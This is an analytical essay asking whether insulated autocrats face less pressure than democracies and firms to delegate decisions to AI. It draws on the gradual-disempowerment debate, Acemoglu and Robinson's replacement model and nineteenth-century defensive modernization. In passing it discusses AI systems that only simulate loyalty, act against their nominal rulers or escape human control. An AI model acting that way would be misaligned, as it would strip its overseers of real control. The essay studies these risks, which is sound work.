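# Do Insulated Authoritarian Rulers Face Weaker Pressure to Delegate to AI than Democracies and Firms?

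## The argument that insulated rulers can refuse to delegate

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials, officers and judges used to do by themselves, and some researchers expect people to lose control of their governments as a result. They expect this to happen through competition rather than a coup by machines, with any government, party or company that keeps slow human decision-makers losing ground to rivals that replace theirs. A common objection is that this may hold for democracies and private firms but not for a dictator, who faces neither voters nor business rivals and can refuse to delegate. Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from and how much of it reaches an authoritarian ruler.

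Every government has to decide whether to allow projects such as a chemical plant beside a river. Traditionally, a clerk checks the application, an engineer reviews the drawings, an inspector visits the site, and a regional director reads their reports and signs. The people a decision passes through before it takes effect form a human decision chain. The process may take a year, and anyone in the chain can raise a doubt, lose the file or ask for a bribe.

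Now suppose an AI system reads the application and drafts a decision within minutes, but the director still has to sign. If he weighs the draft against everything else he knows and can easily send it back, the ministry is making advisory use of AI, in which the system informs a decision that a person still makes. If he receives three hundred drafts a day and changes one a month, his signature is a formality and the ministry has delegated the decision. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or settle it in practice because the human in charge rarely departs from its output. The ministry would also be delegating, more openly, if it removed the director and let the system issue permits by itself.

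Delegation is hard to detect when an official still signs the AI's drafts. A director who checks every draft and finds it sound leaves much the same paper trail as one who has stopped reading. Only a run of bad drafts would reveal the difference, and few ministries plant bad drafts as a test.

### Why states would adopt AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry about losing control in this piecemeal way. The title is their term for the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces people in them step by step, without a sudden takeover. They start from the idea that states have treated people tolerably well partly because states needed them. Elections are the visible check, but they think a less visible one may be more important: a state depends on its people's taxes, labour and military service,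 and on officials who can stall. Autocracies share this dependence. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and the threat of a coup or an uprising limits what its ruler dares to do.

Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families and give less attention to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make other states less dependent on their citizens too, as machines produce most of the taxable wealth and take over much of the policing and fighting.

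Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why a state might go along with this. The first is geopolitical competition, since a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI more power. In the chemical plant example, the neighbouring country builds its factories a year sooner. The second is administrative efficiency. Software can work around the clock, applies rules more consistently than clerks do, and may cost less in the long run. The third is enhanced control. Officials take bribes, build their own followings and sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. An AI system that its owner really controls does none of this, and it can also help watch the population. They expect enhanced control to appeal most to states that put stability and control above other values.

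The paper's case about states rests on foreign rivals, a payroll, and subordinates who may not be loyal, all of which a dictator has to deal with too. It doesn't depend on elections, and it hardly depends on markets, except in so far as a strong economy makes a strong state. Market pressure is part of the paper's separate account of firms, in which a company that insists on strict human oversight may end up unable to compete. Anyone who offers the dictator as a counterexample has to show that the pressures from rivals, payroll and subordinates are weak.

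The authors also describe how politicians could lose control while still making the decisions in name. They would turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A head of government would then be in the same position as the director with three hundred drafts. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that politicians would become "passthroughs" for AI systems, and that this would probably serve the public better in the short run.

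### Davidson's objection and the replies to it

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. He accepted that ordinary citizens might lose their influence once states stopped needing their labour. But he found it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose theirs unless the AI is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues something other than what the people in charge of it want.

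His reasoning depends on how few people are involved. The United States, China and a small number of companies matter most, and he puts the people who control them in the dozens. If engineers have solved alignment, each of these people can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI assistant where current policy leads, and it will tell them if the answer is their own ruin. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which game theorists call a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by cheating once, but the other can punish it in the next round, so cooperation can last. Davidson guessed that futures in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes such concentration as a tiny number of people controlling the AI systems that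 run the economy, the government and the military, without effective oversight.

Davidson expects humans, including leaders, to leave almost all decisions to AI rather than refuse to delegate. He welcomes this if the AI is aligned, because he thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. In his account, leaders delegate decisions but keep power, much as a company's owner can let a manager run it.

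Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied in the discussion under Davidson's post that a ruler can keep formal power but lose real power. Much of what happens in Britain still happens in the king's name. The predecessors of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. Today the monarch has no real say in the duties or the spending. Kulveit thinks the head of a large state is often more its servant than its master, and he expects AI systems inside a government to follow the institution's interests over those of its nominal leader.

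The example of the crown is weaker than it looks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up most of their remaining power with the fate of Louis XVI in mind. On that reading, the history resembles an open takeover followed by some prudent concessions, rather than a gradual and quiet loss of power. Davidson asked why office-holders who saw themselves losing power would not simply change the AI's goals.

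Kulveit had already described a dilemma about whom government AI should serve. If it serves the state in general, the humans at the top end up rubber-stamping its work. If it serves one particular person, such as the American president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and the citizens would fight. That resistance is a serious obstacle for a president but much less of one for a ruler who is already a personal dictator. Such a ruler may be better placed than any elected leader to keep AI loyal to one person. This strengthens Davidson's claim that those at the top can hold on to power, but it gives no reason to think that such a ruler would keep the clerks and inspectors.

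David Krueger, another co-author, disputed the assumption that elites would coordinate. Cooperation produces gains, but there is no clearly correct way to split them, so a bargain can fail even though everyone would benefit. Leaders may also knowingly accept a deal that is bad in the long run: a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI takes full control of their domain. Once some leaders take such deals, those who do care about the distant future have to match them or drop out of the contest early. Davidson thought this story tacitly assumed misalignment, since a ruler could hand over to an AI that represents the ruler's interests. Krueger denied this. He added that he worried more about performance, because he expected safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would keep people from using it even when they had it.

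Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and part of it directly concerns states. Before one country's AI can trust another's promise, it has to inspect the other system's code and training data, which no government wants to open to a rival. He also thought that checks and balances within democracies would make coordination harder. An autocracy has an advantage here because fewer people have to agree, but a secretive regime is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

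The exchange contains little evidence. The analogy to kings is disputed, and the rest is mostly guesswork about how hard a few dozen people would compete. No one had given a concrete idea of how strong the pressure to compete is relative to a leader's selfish interest in keeping control, and Davidson asked for one.

### The insulation argument

Davidson's doubts apply to every leader, elected or not. The objection about dictators is narrower, and it makes a claim that he does not make, namely that some rulers can keep humans in charge of decisions. An insulated ruler is one whom voters cannot readily remove and whose state does not depend on winning in open markets. The argument then goes:

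1. Those in power delegate decisions to AI because competitors who delegate would otherwise displace them.
2. This competition takes place mainly through elections and markets.
3. An insulated ruler escapes both.
4. An insulated ruler can therefore keep human decision chains and stay in power.

The argument is coherent, but its conclusion is only that insulated rulers can refuse to delegate. It doesn't establish how much pressure they face to delegate or how much they actually do. A dictator under no pressure might still replace the permit office with software because it is cheaper, or because the regional director has too many allies.

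Rulers also lose more by refusing to delegate as AI improves. At the end of 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A ministry that kept its clerks ten years ago gave up very little, but one that shuts out AI today gives up a good deal of cheap, capable desk work. A ruler has to weigh that loss against the risk of relying on systems that nobody fully controls, since methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

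"Insulated" covers several kinds of safety that do not always come together. Safety from voters is the easiest to recognise, but a ruler who has it may still be vulnerable to elite rivals. The World (2022), a news outlet, distinguishes autocrats whom the heads of powerful institutions and factions hold in check from personalist rulers, who have outmanoeuvred other elites and concentrated power in their own hands. Foreigners may be unable to tell which kind of autocrat a ruler is, but the difference could matter a lot for delegation. A general who can depose the ruler is in a position to object when software replaces the general's staff, but that same power gives the ruler a reason to want the software.

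The third source of pressure is markets. A state that lives on oil does not need to tax a productive population, but it does have to sell the oil, and a fall in the price can leave it unable to pay its soldiers. The fourth is foreign enemies, though distance, a nuclear arsenal or a powerful ally gives some protection. Few rulers are safe from all four pressures. A Gulf monarch may have nothing to fear from voters and still worry about being overthrown by a cousin or attacked by a neighbouring state. The definition of an insulated ruler covers only voters and markets, so it includes many rulers who still fear rivals at home or enemies abroad.

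The claim that competition runs mainly through elections and markets is weakest when it comes to military and economic rivalry between states, which acts on every kind of regime. If a country with faster targeting, cheaper administration or quicker factory permits can defeat or dominate its neighbours, their rulers face pressure to keep up whether or not they hold elections. The strength of that pressure depends on how often rivalry brings down regimes that lag behind, and how quickly. Badly run states can last for decades, whereas a firm that falls behind can go bankrupt in a few years.

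Elections may discourage delegation to AI, whereas the argument needs them to encourage it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects voters to keep choosing politicians who promise human oversight, and to keep being disappointed, because competitive pressure will constrain whichever party wins. If he is right about what voters want, a ruler who abolishes elections removes a source of pressure against delegation.

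The other weak point is the assumption that rulers delegate only because a competitor forces them to. Enhanced control, the last of the three attractions Kulveit and colleagues list, applies even without a competitor. A ruler who fears disloyal officials has a reason to replace them with machines, and that reason may grow stronger as the ruler's distrust grows. But the same fear can also lead a ruler to refuse to delegate. People have to build the system, supply its chips and maintain it, and a ruler who has kept any minister from becoming indispensable may not want to depend on these people either.

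## When a secure ruler adopts or blocks a new technology

Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", even though a railway would have made his subjects richer and given him more to tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) explains refusals of this kind by the political replacement effect, a ruler's reluctance to adopt a useful technology because it makes him more likely to lose power. The paper is about factories and railways, but its model bears directly on the insulation argument because it covers how a ruler's security affects his decision to adopt or block a technology.

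### The order of moves

The model has citizens, a ruler and an endless line of people who want his job. A new technology multiplies the country's output by α (alpha), which is greater than 1, and costs nothing to introduce. "Technology" has a broad meaning here, so a legal code that encourages investment counts as well as a machine. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler adopts the technology or blocks it.
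2. Chance determines how much it would cost the country to replace him.
3. The citizens, who now know that cost, keep him or replace him.
4. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to adopt the technology.
5. Whoever is then in power collects taxes.

The ruler takes a fixed share of output, the most he can get before people hide their work from the tax collector. If he loses power, he gets nothing from then on. He therefore cares about both how much there is to tax and his chance of staying in power. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because he already holds power for that period and only the revenue matters. Citizens whose ruler blocks the technology know this, which gives them a reason to replace him.

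Acemoglu and Robinson expect similar results if rulers lose power through revolutions or coups rather than elections, so their model also covers dictators.

### Why innovation can cost a ruler his power

In the model, adopting a technology can make a ruler easier to remove. Without this assumption, no ruler in the model would block a technology, because richer citizens have less reason to replace him and he has more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several ways in which the assumption could hold.

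New technology may enrich a rival group. Nineteenth-century industrialization made fortunes for factory owners and merchants, who used the money to take political influence from kings and landowners.

A new technology may also change where unrest is likely. A ruler with 100,000 soldiers and ten provinces, two of them restive, can station 50,000 soldiers in each of those two. If new industry then changes who gains and who loses, there may still be only two restive provinces, but he no longer knows which they are and has to spread his army across all ten, with 10,000 soldiers in each.

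Finally, a ruler is in power partly because his talents suit the country as it is. A ruler who has survived for twenty years by managing landowners may be no good at managing industrialists.

The citizens might try to pay the ruler to allow the technology, since it makes the country as a whole richer. But he knows in advance that nobody will have to keep paying him once he has lost power.

### The condition for adopting

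The cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology, as a fraction of output, is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere from μ − 1/2 to μ + 1/2, where μ (mu) measures his entrenchment. At μ = 0 he has no advantage over a challenger, and half the time the country would gain by replacing him. If he has blocked the technology, the range centres on γμ instead. γ (gamma) measures how much innovation erodes his entrenchment, and in the original model it is at least 1. At γ = 3, he is three times as entrenched under the old technology as under the new one.

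The ruler's chances of survival follow from this. If he has adopted, the citizens have the technology whether they keep him or not, so they replace him only when doing so costs less than nothing. He survives with probability 1/2 + μ. If he has blocked it, replacing him also brings the gain from the technology, α − 1, so they replace him whenever the cost is smaller than that gain. He then survives with probability 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1). He adopts if

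αP[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P keeps each probability between 0 and 1, turning anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The left side is his chance of surviving adoption multiplied by the growth in what he can tax. The right side is his chance of surviving a refusal, with revenue unchanged.

Take a technology that raises output by a fifth (α = 1.2) and a γ of 3:

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Chance of survival if he blocks, and value of blocking | Choice |
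|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1 | Adopts |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | Adopts |

The ruler blocks the technology only when μ is between about 1/6 and 1/3. Below 1/6, the ruler has so little entrenchment that losing some of it matters less than the citizens' wish for the technology. In this example, a ruler who blocks is certain to survive once μ reaches about 0.23. Further entrenchment can't make blocking any safer, but it continues to make adoption safer, and by 1/3 the extra revenue is worth the remaining risk.

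Rulers therefore adopt new technology when political competition is strong, block it when competition is moderate, and adopt it when competition is weak.

### What strong insulation changes

A ruler with a μ of 0 is under pressure to adopt, because refusing cuts his chance of survival from 50 to 30 per cent. At 0.2 he is under pressure to block, because adopting cuts his chance of survival from 90 to 70 per cent. At 0.5 he is under no pressure, because he is certain to survive either way, and he adopts for the money.

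The model thus supports part of the insulation argument. Leaving foreign enemies aside, a thoroughly secure ruler can refuse a useful technology and stay in power. But the model gives no reason to expect him to refuse, because strong insulation removes the fear of adopting as well as the pressure to adopt. The ruler most likely to refuse is fairly safe but could still lose everything.

However, the prediction that secure rulers adopt new technology is fragile because it depends on the model's assumptions that adoption is free and that the ruler wants only revenue. A secure ruler who enjoys making decisions himself, or who objects to machines on religious grounds, can reject the technology without being punished for it.

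μ covers threats from everyone at home, so a ruler who faces no elections isn't necessarily at the top of the scale. A personalist dictator who has defeated every rival may well have a μ above 0.5, but one whose generals could depose him may be somewhere in the middle, where blocking happens.

A ruler is more likely to block a new technology if he has income that doesn't depend on it. Acemoglu and Robinson had land rents in mind, but oil income would have much the same effect. In the example above, a ruler with a μ of 0.15 adopts by a narrow margin, 0.78 against 0.75. Suppose he also has a fixed outside income that he would lose with his throne, and values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's. He then blocks the technology if the outside income exceeds about 42 per cent of his tax revenue. For a ruler who is certain to survive either way, the outside income makes no difference.

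### Adding a foreign enemy

Acemoglu and Robinson then let the ruler learn of a single, unexpected threat of an invasion in which he would lose everything. The invader's chances depend on the severity of the threat, φ (phi), and on how advanced its technology is relative to the ruler's existing technology, δ (delta). They assume that a country that produces more defends itself better. The ruler escapes invasion with probability P[α/φδ] if he adopts and P[1/φδ] if he blocks. These probabilities multiply the left and right sides of the adoption condition, respectively.

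The ruler with a μ of 0.2 blocked the technology earlier because blocking was worth 0.90 to him and adopting 0.84. When φδ is 1.5, his chance of escaping invasion is 0.8 if he adopts and about 0.67 if he blocks. Adopting is then worth 0.672 and blocking 0.60, so he adopts. With these numbers, no ruler blocks the technology at any level of entrenchment.

The foreign threat also affects a ruler who is completely secure at home. He could freely refuse a new technology before the threat arose, but refusing now lowers his chance of keeping power from 80 to 67 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this part of the model to explain why Russia industrialised after losing the Crimean War and why Japan did so after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

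### Britain, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary

The model is meant to explain why some European countries industrialized so much faster than others. The paper cites the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1800 and 1913, Britain rose from 16 to 115 and Germany from 8 to 85, while Russia rose only from 6 to 20 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32.

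In the authors' reading, British landowners tolerated industrialization, even though it hurt land values, because they felt safe. The House of Lords protected their interests, they gave up political power slowly, and many had money in trade as well as land. Their tolerance fits the authors' view that elites mind losing power more than losing income.

The Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, opposed factories in the east in the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared socialism. Their resistance faded after the revolution of 1848 as they became more secure, first through an alliance with industrialists and later through a constitution that let Prussia's conservative elite block national laws.

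In Russia and Austria-Hungary, monarchs and nobles were strong enough to stop industrialization and feared what it would do to them. They also drew large incomes from semi-feudal estates. Russia built only one railway line during the reign of Nicholas I, from 1825 to 1855. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 working paper quotes his finance minister's complaint that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Austria built its first line only after Emperor Francis died in 1835.

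Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative and say that firmer conclusions need statistical tests. But they have no independent measure of how entrenched each elite was. The tsar appointed every minister himself and no policy went ahead without his agreement. Formally, he was far more secure than the British aristocracy, so the model fits Russia only if he was less secure than he looked.

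That is possible. The working paper describes the Ottoman sultan Selim III, who began military and fiscal reforms in 1792 and 1793. Established groups that felt threatened by the reforms joined forces and deposed him in 1807. But the paper also says that blocking in the Ottoman Empire and China could reflect a high γ, with rulers who were secure only as long as nothing changed. These two explanations are so flexible that it is hard to think of a refusal the model couldn't explain.

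Vasily Arslanov (2016), in *Geography, Institutions and the Roots of Global Inequality*, finds a systematic bias in how Acemoglu and Robinson read history in their later book *Why Nations Fail*, which relies on the same fear of change. One of the book's cases is William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589. Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she thought the machine would turn her subjects into beggars. Arslanov points out that the book omits that Henry IV of France then invited Lee over, that Lee set up a workshop in Rouen, and that his son later founded a successful firm in London. Neither monarch faced an election, yet only Henry welcomed the machine. Arslanov's criticism doesn't address the formulas, but it is a good reason to treat the country histories as illustrations.

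*Testing the political replacement effect* (Navarra, 2012) analyzed 102 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found strong statistical support for the theory. However, the outcome it studied was market-oriented economic reform, which a government can carry out without adopting new technology.

### How well the model fits AI

Acemoglu and Robinson did not apply this model to AI. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) draws a parallel between the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and today's decisions about AI, but he uses a different framework. Applying the replacement effect to AI extends their work, and the effect fits some aspects of AI better than others.

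The biggest doubt concerns γ. Factories brought discontented workers together in cities, whereas AI may help a ruler watch them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of unrest across China with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Purchases rose in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. To test whether the systems worked, they looked at weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more of this AI, while AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition also later hired fewer staff. This fits the claim in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

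For a technology like this, γ is probably below 1, outside the range that Acemoglu and Robinson allow. The ruler is then more entrenched with the technology than without it, and the formula implies that he adopts it, however secure he is. With α at 1.2, μ at 0.2 and γ at 0.5, he has a 70 per cent chance of survival if he adopts and 40 per cent if he refuses. In a footnote to the working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson similarly observe that rulers will always adopt a technology that raises output without raising the risk of replacement.

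*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view of the long run. On this account, AI agents can break the law or undermine the regime, and they can only simulate loyalty to the Party or the nation. The regime also has to manage growing numbers of citizens whom AI has made redundant. That would put γ above 1. This is a forecast without data, while the Chinese evidence is solid but covers one narrow tool. Both could be right, because a camera network does little besides pick out protesters, whereas an agent that runs the permit office may do things nobody ordered, and the engineers who maintain it gain power over the ministry. A nervous ruler could sensibly buy the cameras and block the agent. γ depends largely on whether the ruler really controls the AI, which is also Kulveit and colleagues' condition for enhanced control.

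The model's prediction for weakly entrenched leaders (low values of μ) is also doubtful. It assumes that citizens always want the technology because it raises their incomes. If voters would rather keep humans in charge, as Duvenaud expects, a weakly entrenched leader might lose office for delegating to AI, and so would face pressure to refuse.

A ruler could also adopt AI but refuse to delegate decisions to it. In the basic model, no ruler blocks a technology that at least doubles output, because even a 50 per cent chance of surviving with twice the revenue is as good as certain survival without it. Advanced AI might be worth that much to a state that would otherwise have none. But a ruler can get much of that gain by using AI only for advice, so the α that matters for delegation is the further gain from removing the human officials. If that is only 2 per cent and γ stays at 3, rulers block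 delegation at every μ from about 0.015 to 0.48, which covers nearly every ruler who isn't completely secure. Foreign rivalry or better AI could change a ruler's mind by increasing what he loses by keeping the officials.

In the model, a ruler loses power only if another person replaces him. A ruler who signs whatever an AI system drafts keeps his position and his tax revenue, so in the model he has lost nothing.

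## What military defeat and foreign threat did to autocracies that resisted change

In 1931 Joseph Stalin told Soviet factory managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. He faced no elections and had already beaten his rivals in the Party, so the pressure he described came from abroad.

Acemoglu and Robinson's formula for a foreign threat assumes that the ruler knows how strong the invader is, but rulers often don't. An army that can put down peasant revolts may be hopeless against a modern enemy, and the officers who could tell the ruler so have good reason to keep quiet. He learns of the army's weakness when it loses a war. Defeat also puts his throne at risk and embarrasses the opponents of reform, who then find it harder to defend the old army.

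After a military defeat or foreign threat, regimes often undertake what historians call defensive modernization, in which they reform and adopt technology to avoid defeat or domination by foreign powers. But defeat also leaves the ruler with less money and prestige, so he may have more reason to reform and less power to do it.

### Imitation and selection

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in 1979 that states come to resemble each other because no world government protects them. Each has to look after itself, so it copies the military methods of the most successful states. Waltz compared this to competition between firms in a market. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes the process as a loop in which one state finds a better way to generate power, its rival copies the method and then tries to outdo it, and the first state copies the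 rival's improvement.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a broader version called military–economic adaptationism. People can arrange a society around its technology in many ways, but military and economic competition favors some arrangements over others. A society whose arrangements make it weak has to change them or lose ground to a stronger one, so fewer kinds of arrangement survive over time, even if nobody intends this.

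Dafoe's claim applies only under certain conditions, the most prominent being scale. The spread of firearms or railways can look inevitable over centuries and continents, but personal taste, politics and accident can do much to shape what happens in one ministry over one decade. Competition drives the whole process, so the process should also be weaker wherever a state has no capable enemy within reach.

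Military competition puts pressure on states, and a state can adapt by removing its ruler. The insulation argument is about whether rulers stay in power, so a country that modernized after overthrowing its dynasty counts against the argument, even though the country did well.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests whether rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology, using records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how unevenly population, soldiers, military spending, steel and energy use were distributed among states. When a few states hold most of these resources, they argue, the others have less to gain from competing. Use of a new technology grew by about 4.3 per cent a year at the average level of concentration and by 5.6 per cent when concentration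 was one standard deviation lower. The relationship was about a fifth stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country defend itself.

This is decent evidence that rivalry matters on average. But concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so other worldwide changes at the same time could explain part of the result. Actually being at war had a small and uncertain effect, perhaps because war causes destruction as well as frightening governments.

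Sweden, one of their examples, began funding railways in response to a war it did not fight. Its parliament had rejected state funding for more than twenty-five years, and one objection was that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament agreed to large public investments. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Large landowners still opposed it but could no longer stop it.

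### Four empires under threat

Unlike Sweden's king, the rulers of Russia, the Ottoman Empire, Japan and China did not have to work with a parliament, at least when the foreign threat became serious.

| Country | Shock | Time until major reforms | What the ruler gave up | What the ruler kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Defeat in the Crimean War, 1853–56 | 5 years to the end of serfdom, 18 to general conscription | The system of serfdom that had tied the nobles to the throne | Sole power over laws and ministers until 1905–06 |
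| Ottoman Empire | Defeat by Russia in 1792, then by Egypt in 1832 and 1839 | 34 years to the destruction of the old infantry, 47 to wider reform | Arbitrary power over officials' lives and property, and much daily government | The throne and a final say |
| Japan | An American fleet in 1853, Western bombardments in 1863–64 | 15 years to a new government, 20 to conscription and a national land tax | The shogun lost everything | The emperor gained formal supremacy |
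| Qing China | Defeat by Britain in 1842, by Britain and France in 1860 | 19 years to limited reform, 59 to general reform | Control over provincial armies and some taxes | A final say on important matters until 1911 |

Russia had more than a million men under arms during the Crimean War but could not get enough of them to the fighting. No railway ran south from Moscow to the Black Sea. French and British ships could bring reinforcements in about three weeks, while Russian soldiers sometimes marched for three months.

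The defeat also exposed a problem with serfdom, under which landlords in effect owned their peasants. A serf who became a soldier served for up to twenty-five years and left the army a free man. The state therefore could not train many young men for a few years and send them home as a reserve, because doing so would have freed the serfs by stages and filled the villages with trained soldiers. Instead, it had to pay for a huge standing army in peacetime. Alexander II freed some 23 million privately owned serfs in 1861. Russia introduced conscription for men of all classes, with six years of active service, only in 1874, after Prussia's quick victory over France had frightened the Russian war ministry again. Russia's railways grew from about 1,600 kilometres in 1860 to more than 22,000 in 1880.

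It is uncertain how much of this was due to the war. Nicholas I died in 1855, so a new tsar, Alexander II, was making the decisions. Alexander also expressed a fear of revolt at home when he told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below.

The Janissaries, an old Ottoman infantry corps whose members had taken up trades in the capital, resisted modern drill and helped to depose the reforming sultan Selim III. Mahmud II, who came to the throne in 1808, waited until 1826, when the Janissaries had done badly against Greek rebels and lost much of their public support. He then turned artillery on their barracks and raised a new army, planned at first for 12,000 men.

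The Ottoman sultan's own governor in Egypt had a European-style army that beat the sultan's forces at Konya in 1832 and at Nizip in 1839. An edict later that year promised security of life and property, regular taxes and fairer conscription, and began the reforms known as the Tanzimat. The government employed about two thousand scribes at the end of the eighteenth century and tens of thousands of civil officials a century later.

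In Japan the ruler under threat was the shogun, the most powerful of the country's lords, who governed in the name of a figurehead emperor. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), he controlled only about 15 per cent of the country, some 260 lords ran the rest, and there was no national army or treasury. When Commodore Matthew Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, the shogun gave in.

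The shogunate then responded to the threat by starting to build a modern navy, approving the first railway and planning to centralize the country. Those plans helped destroy it, because the domains of Satsuma and Choshu feared that a reformed shogunate would be too strong to overthrow and attacked while they still could. The new government of 1868 continued much of the shogunate's programme. Over the next decade it abolished the domains, turned the samurai's stipends into government bonds and took away their right to carry swords.

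Ordinary Japanese disliked these changes, and some revolted. In some prefectures people believed the government was extracting blood and sending it down the new telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. The government suppressed the revolts and executed many of the leaders, but in 1877 it also lowered the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent of land value.

China's Self-Strengthening Movement, from 1861 to 1895, built arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and some telegraph lines, but left most of the country's institutions unchanged. In 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometres long. In 1894, just before its war with Japan, China had fewer than 500 kilometres of track, while Japan had more than 3,000.

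This kind of selective buying was common. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* finds that since at least 1850 non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology. Buying a battleship gives a ruler a stronger navy without immediately changing the society they govern.

The Qing court also distrusted the officials it needed. It had let provincial officials raise armies and collect a new transit tax to defeat the Taiping Rebellion, which swept southern China from 1850 to 1864. Afterwards, as Koyama and colleagues describe, it quietly encouraged scholars to criticize those officials so that none became too popular. In 1870 it asked Zeng Guofan, who had led the war against the rebels, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin, then declined to defend him when conservatives called him a traitor. Limiting officials' popularity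 made sense for the dynasty, but few would risk proposing a railway when the court might not defend them.

### Why similar threats united Japan and divided China

Japan responded better to foreign threats than China did, even though China had a central bureaucracy and competitive examinations for office when Japan was still divided into feudal domains. Koyama and colleagues explain the difference by the countries' sizes and the number of directions from which enemies could attack.

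This model treats a country as a line of length χ (chi). An enemy at either end does damage that fades with distance inland at a rate α. The government defends the country from a single base, and its strength fades with distance from that base at a rate β. If it leaves a stretch longer than δ unprotected, the people there revolt and the government falls. (α and δ have different meanings here from those in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.) Building strength M costs a fixed amount plus θM², so each extra unit is more expensive than the last.

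If serious enemies appear at both ends, with strengths Λₗ and Λᵣ, a single government has to build

M = (Λₗ + Λᵣ)/2 + βχ/2 − (α + β)δ

The middle term is the problem because a longer country needs a stronger centre just to reach both frontiers, and the cost rises with the square of that strength.

In their example, China has a length of 18, for its eighteen provinces, and Japan a length of 2, for its two main regions. Each unit of length yields 10 in taxes. The fixed cost is 10, θ is 0.1, α is 4, β is 8 and δ is 0.4. Defending against an enemy of strength 20 on China's northern frontier costs a central government about 44 out of its revenue of 180. If a second enemy appears on the coast with a strength just above 1.6, the point at which it can no longer be ignored, a single government would need a strength of 78, at a cost of about 618, more than three times its revenue. Two governments,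 each guarding one frontier, would spend about 54 in total.

In Japan, by contrast, two governments sharing its revenue of 20 go broke once the threat on each side passes 1.6, while a single government stays solvent until 6.8. The single government is also strong enough everywhere to push through land surveys, schools and taxes without further spending. In China, two governments would leave the interior weakly governed and would have to spend more before they could reform it. They would do so only if they expected large gains.

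The numbers are illustrations, chosen to make the results easy to read, but the history roughly matches those results. China's leaders argued in 1874 over whether to defend the land frontier against Russia or the coast against the Western navies, and the court gave the governors of key coastal provinces more responsibility for defence and diplomacy. Russia fits less well. It was larger than China and had rivals from the Baltic to the Pacific, yet its government stayed centralized and built railways. Koyama and colleagues group it with the Ottomans and the Qing as large empires that struggled to reform and then collapsed. But the tsars lasted six decades after the Crimean War, until a world war brought them down.

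Haym and Motin put more weight on the past. When a state has been dominant for centuries, its leaders trust its methods and its elites are proud of them, so they are slow to notice its decline. Japan had long been less powerful than China, and its leaders were quicker to see that it was weak. Haym and Motin compare China to General Motors and Ford, which took years to adapt to Japanese competition in the 1980s. These explanations are difficult to tell apart with only two countries, since Japan was both smaller and more used to being weak. Under either one, a ruler can be in serious danger from abroad and still respond decades late.

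### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

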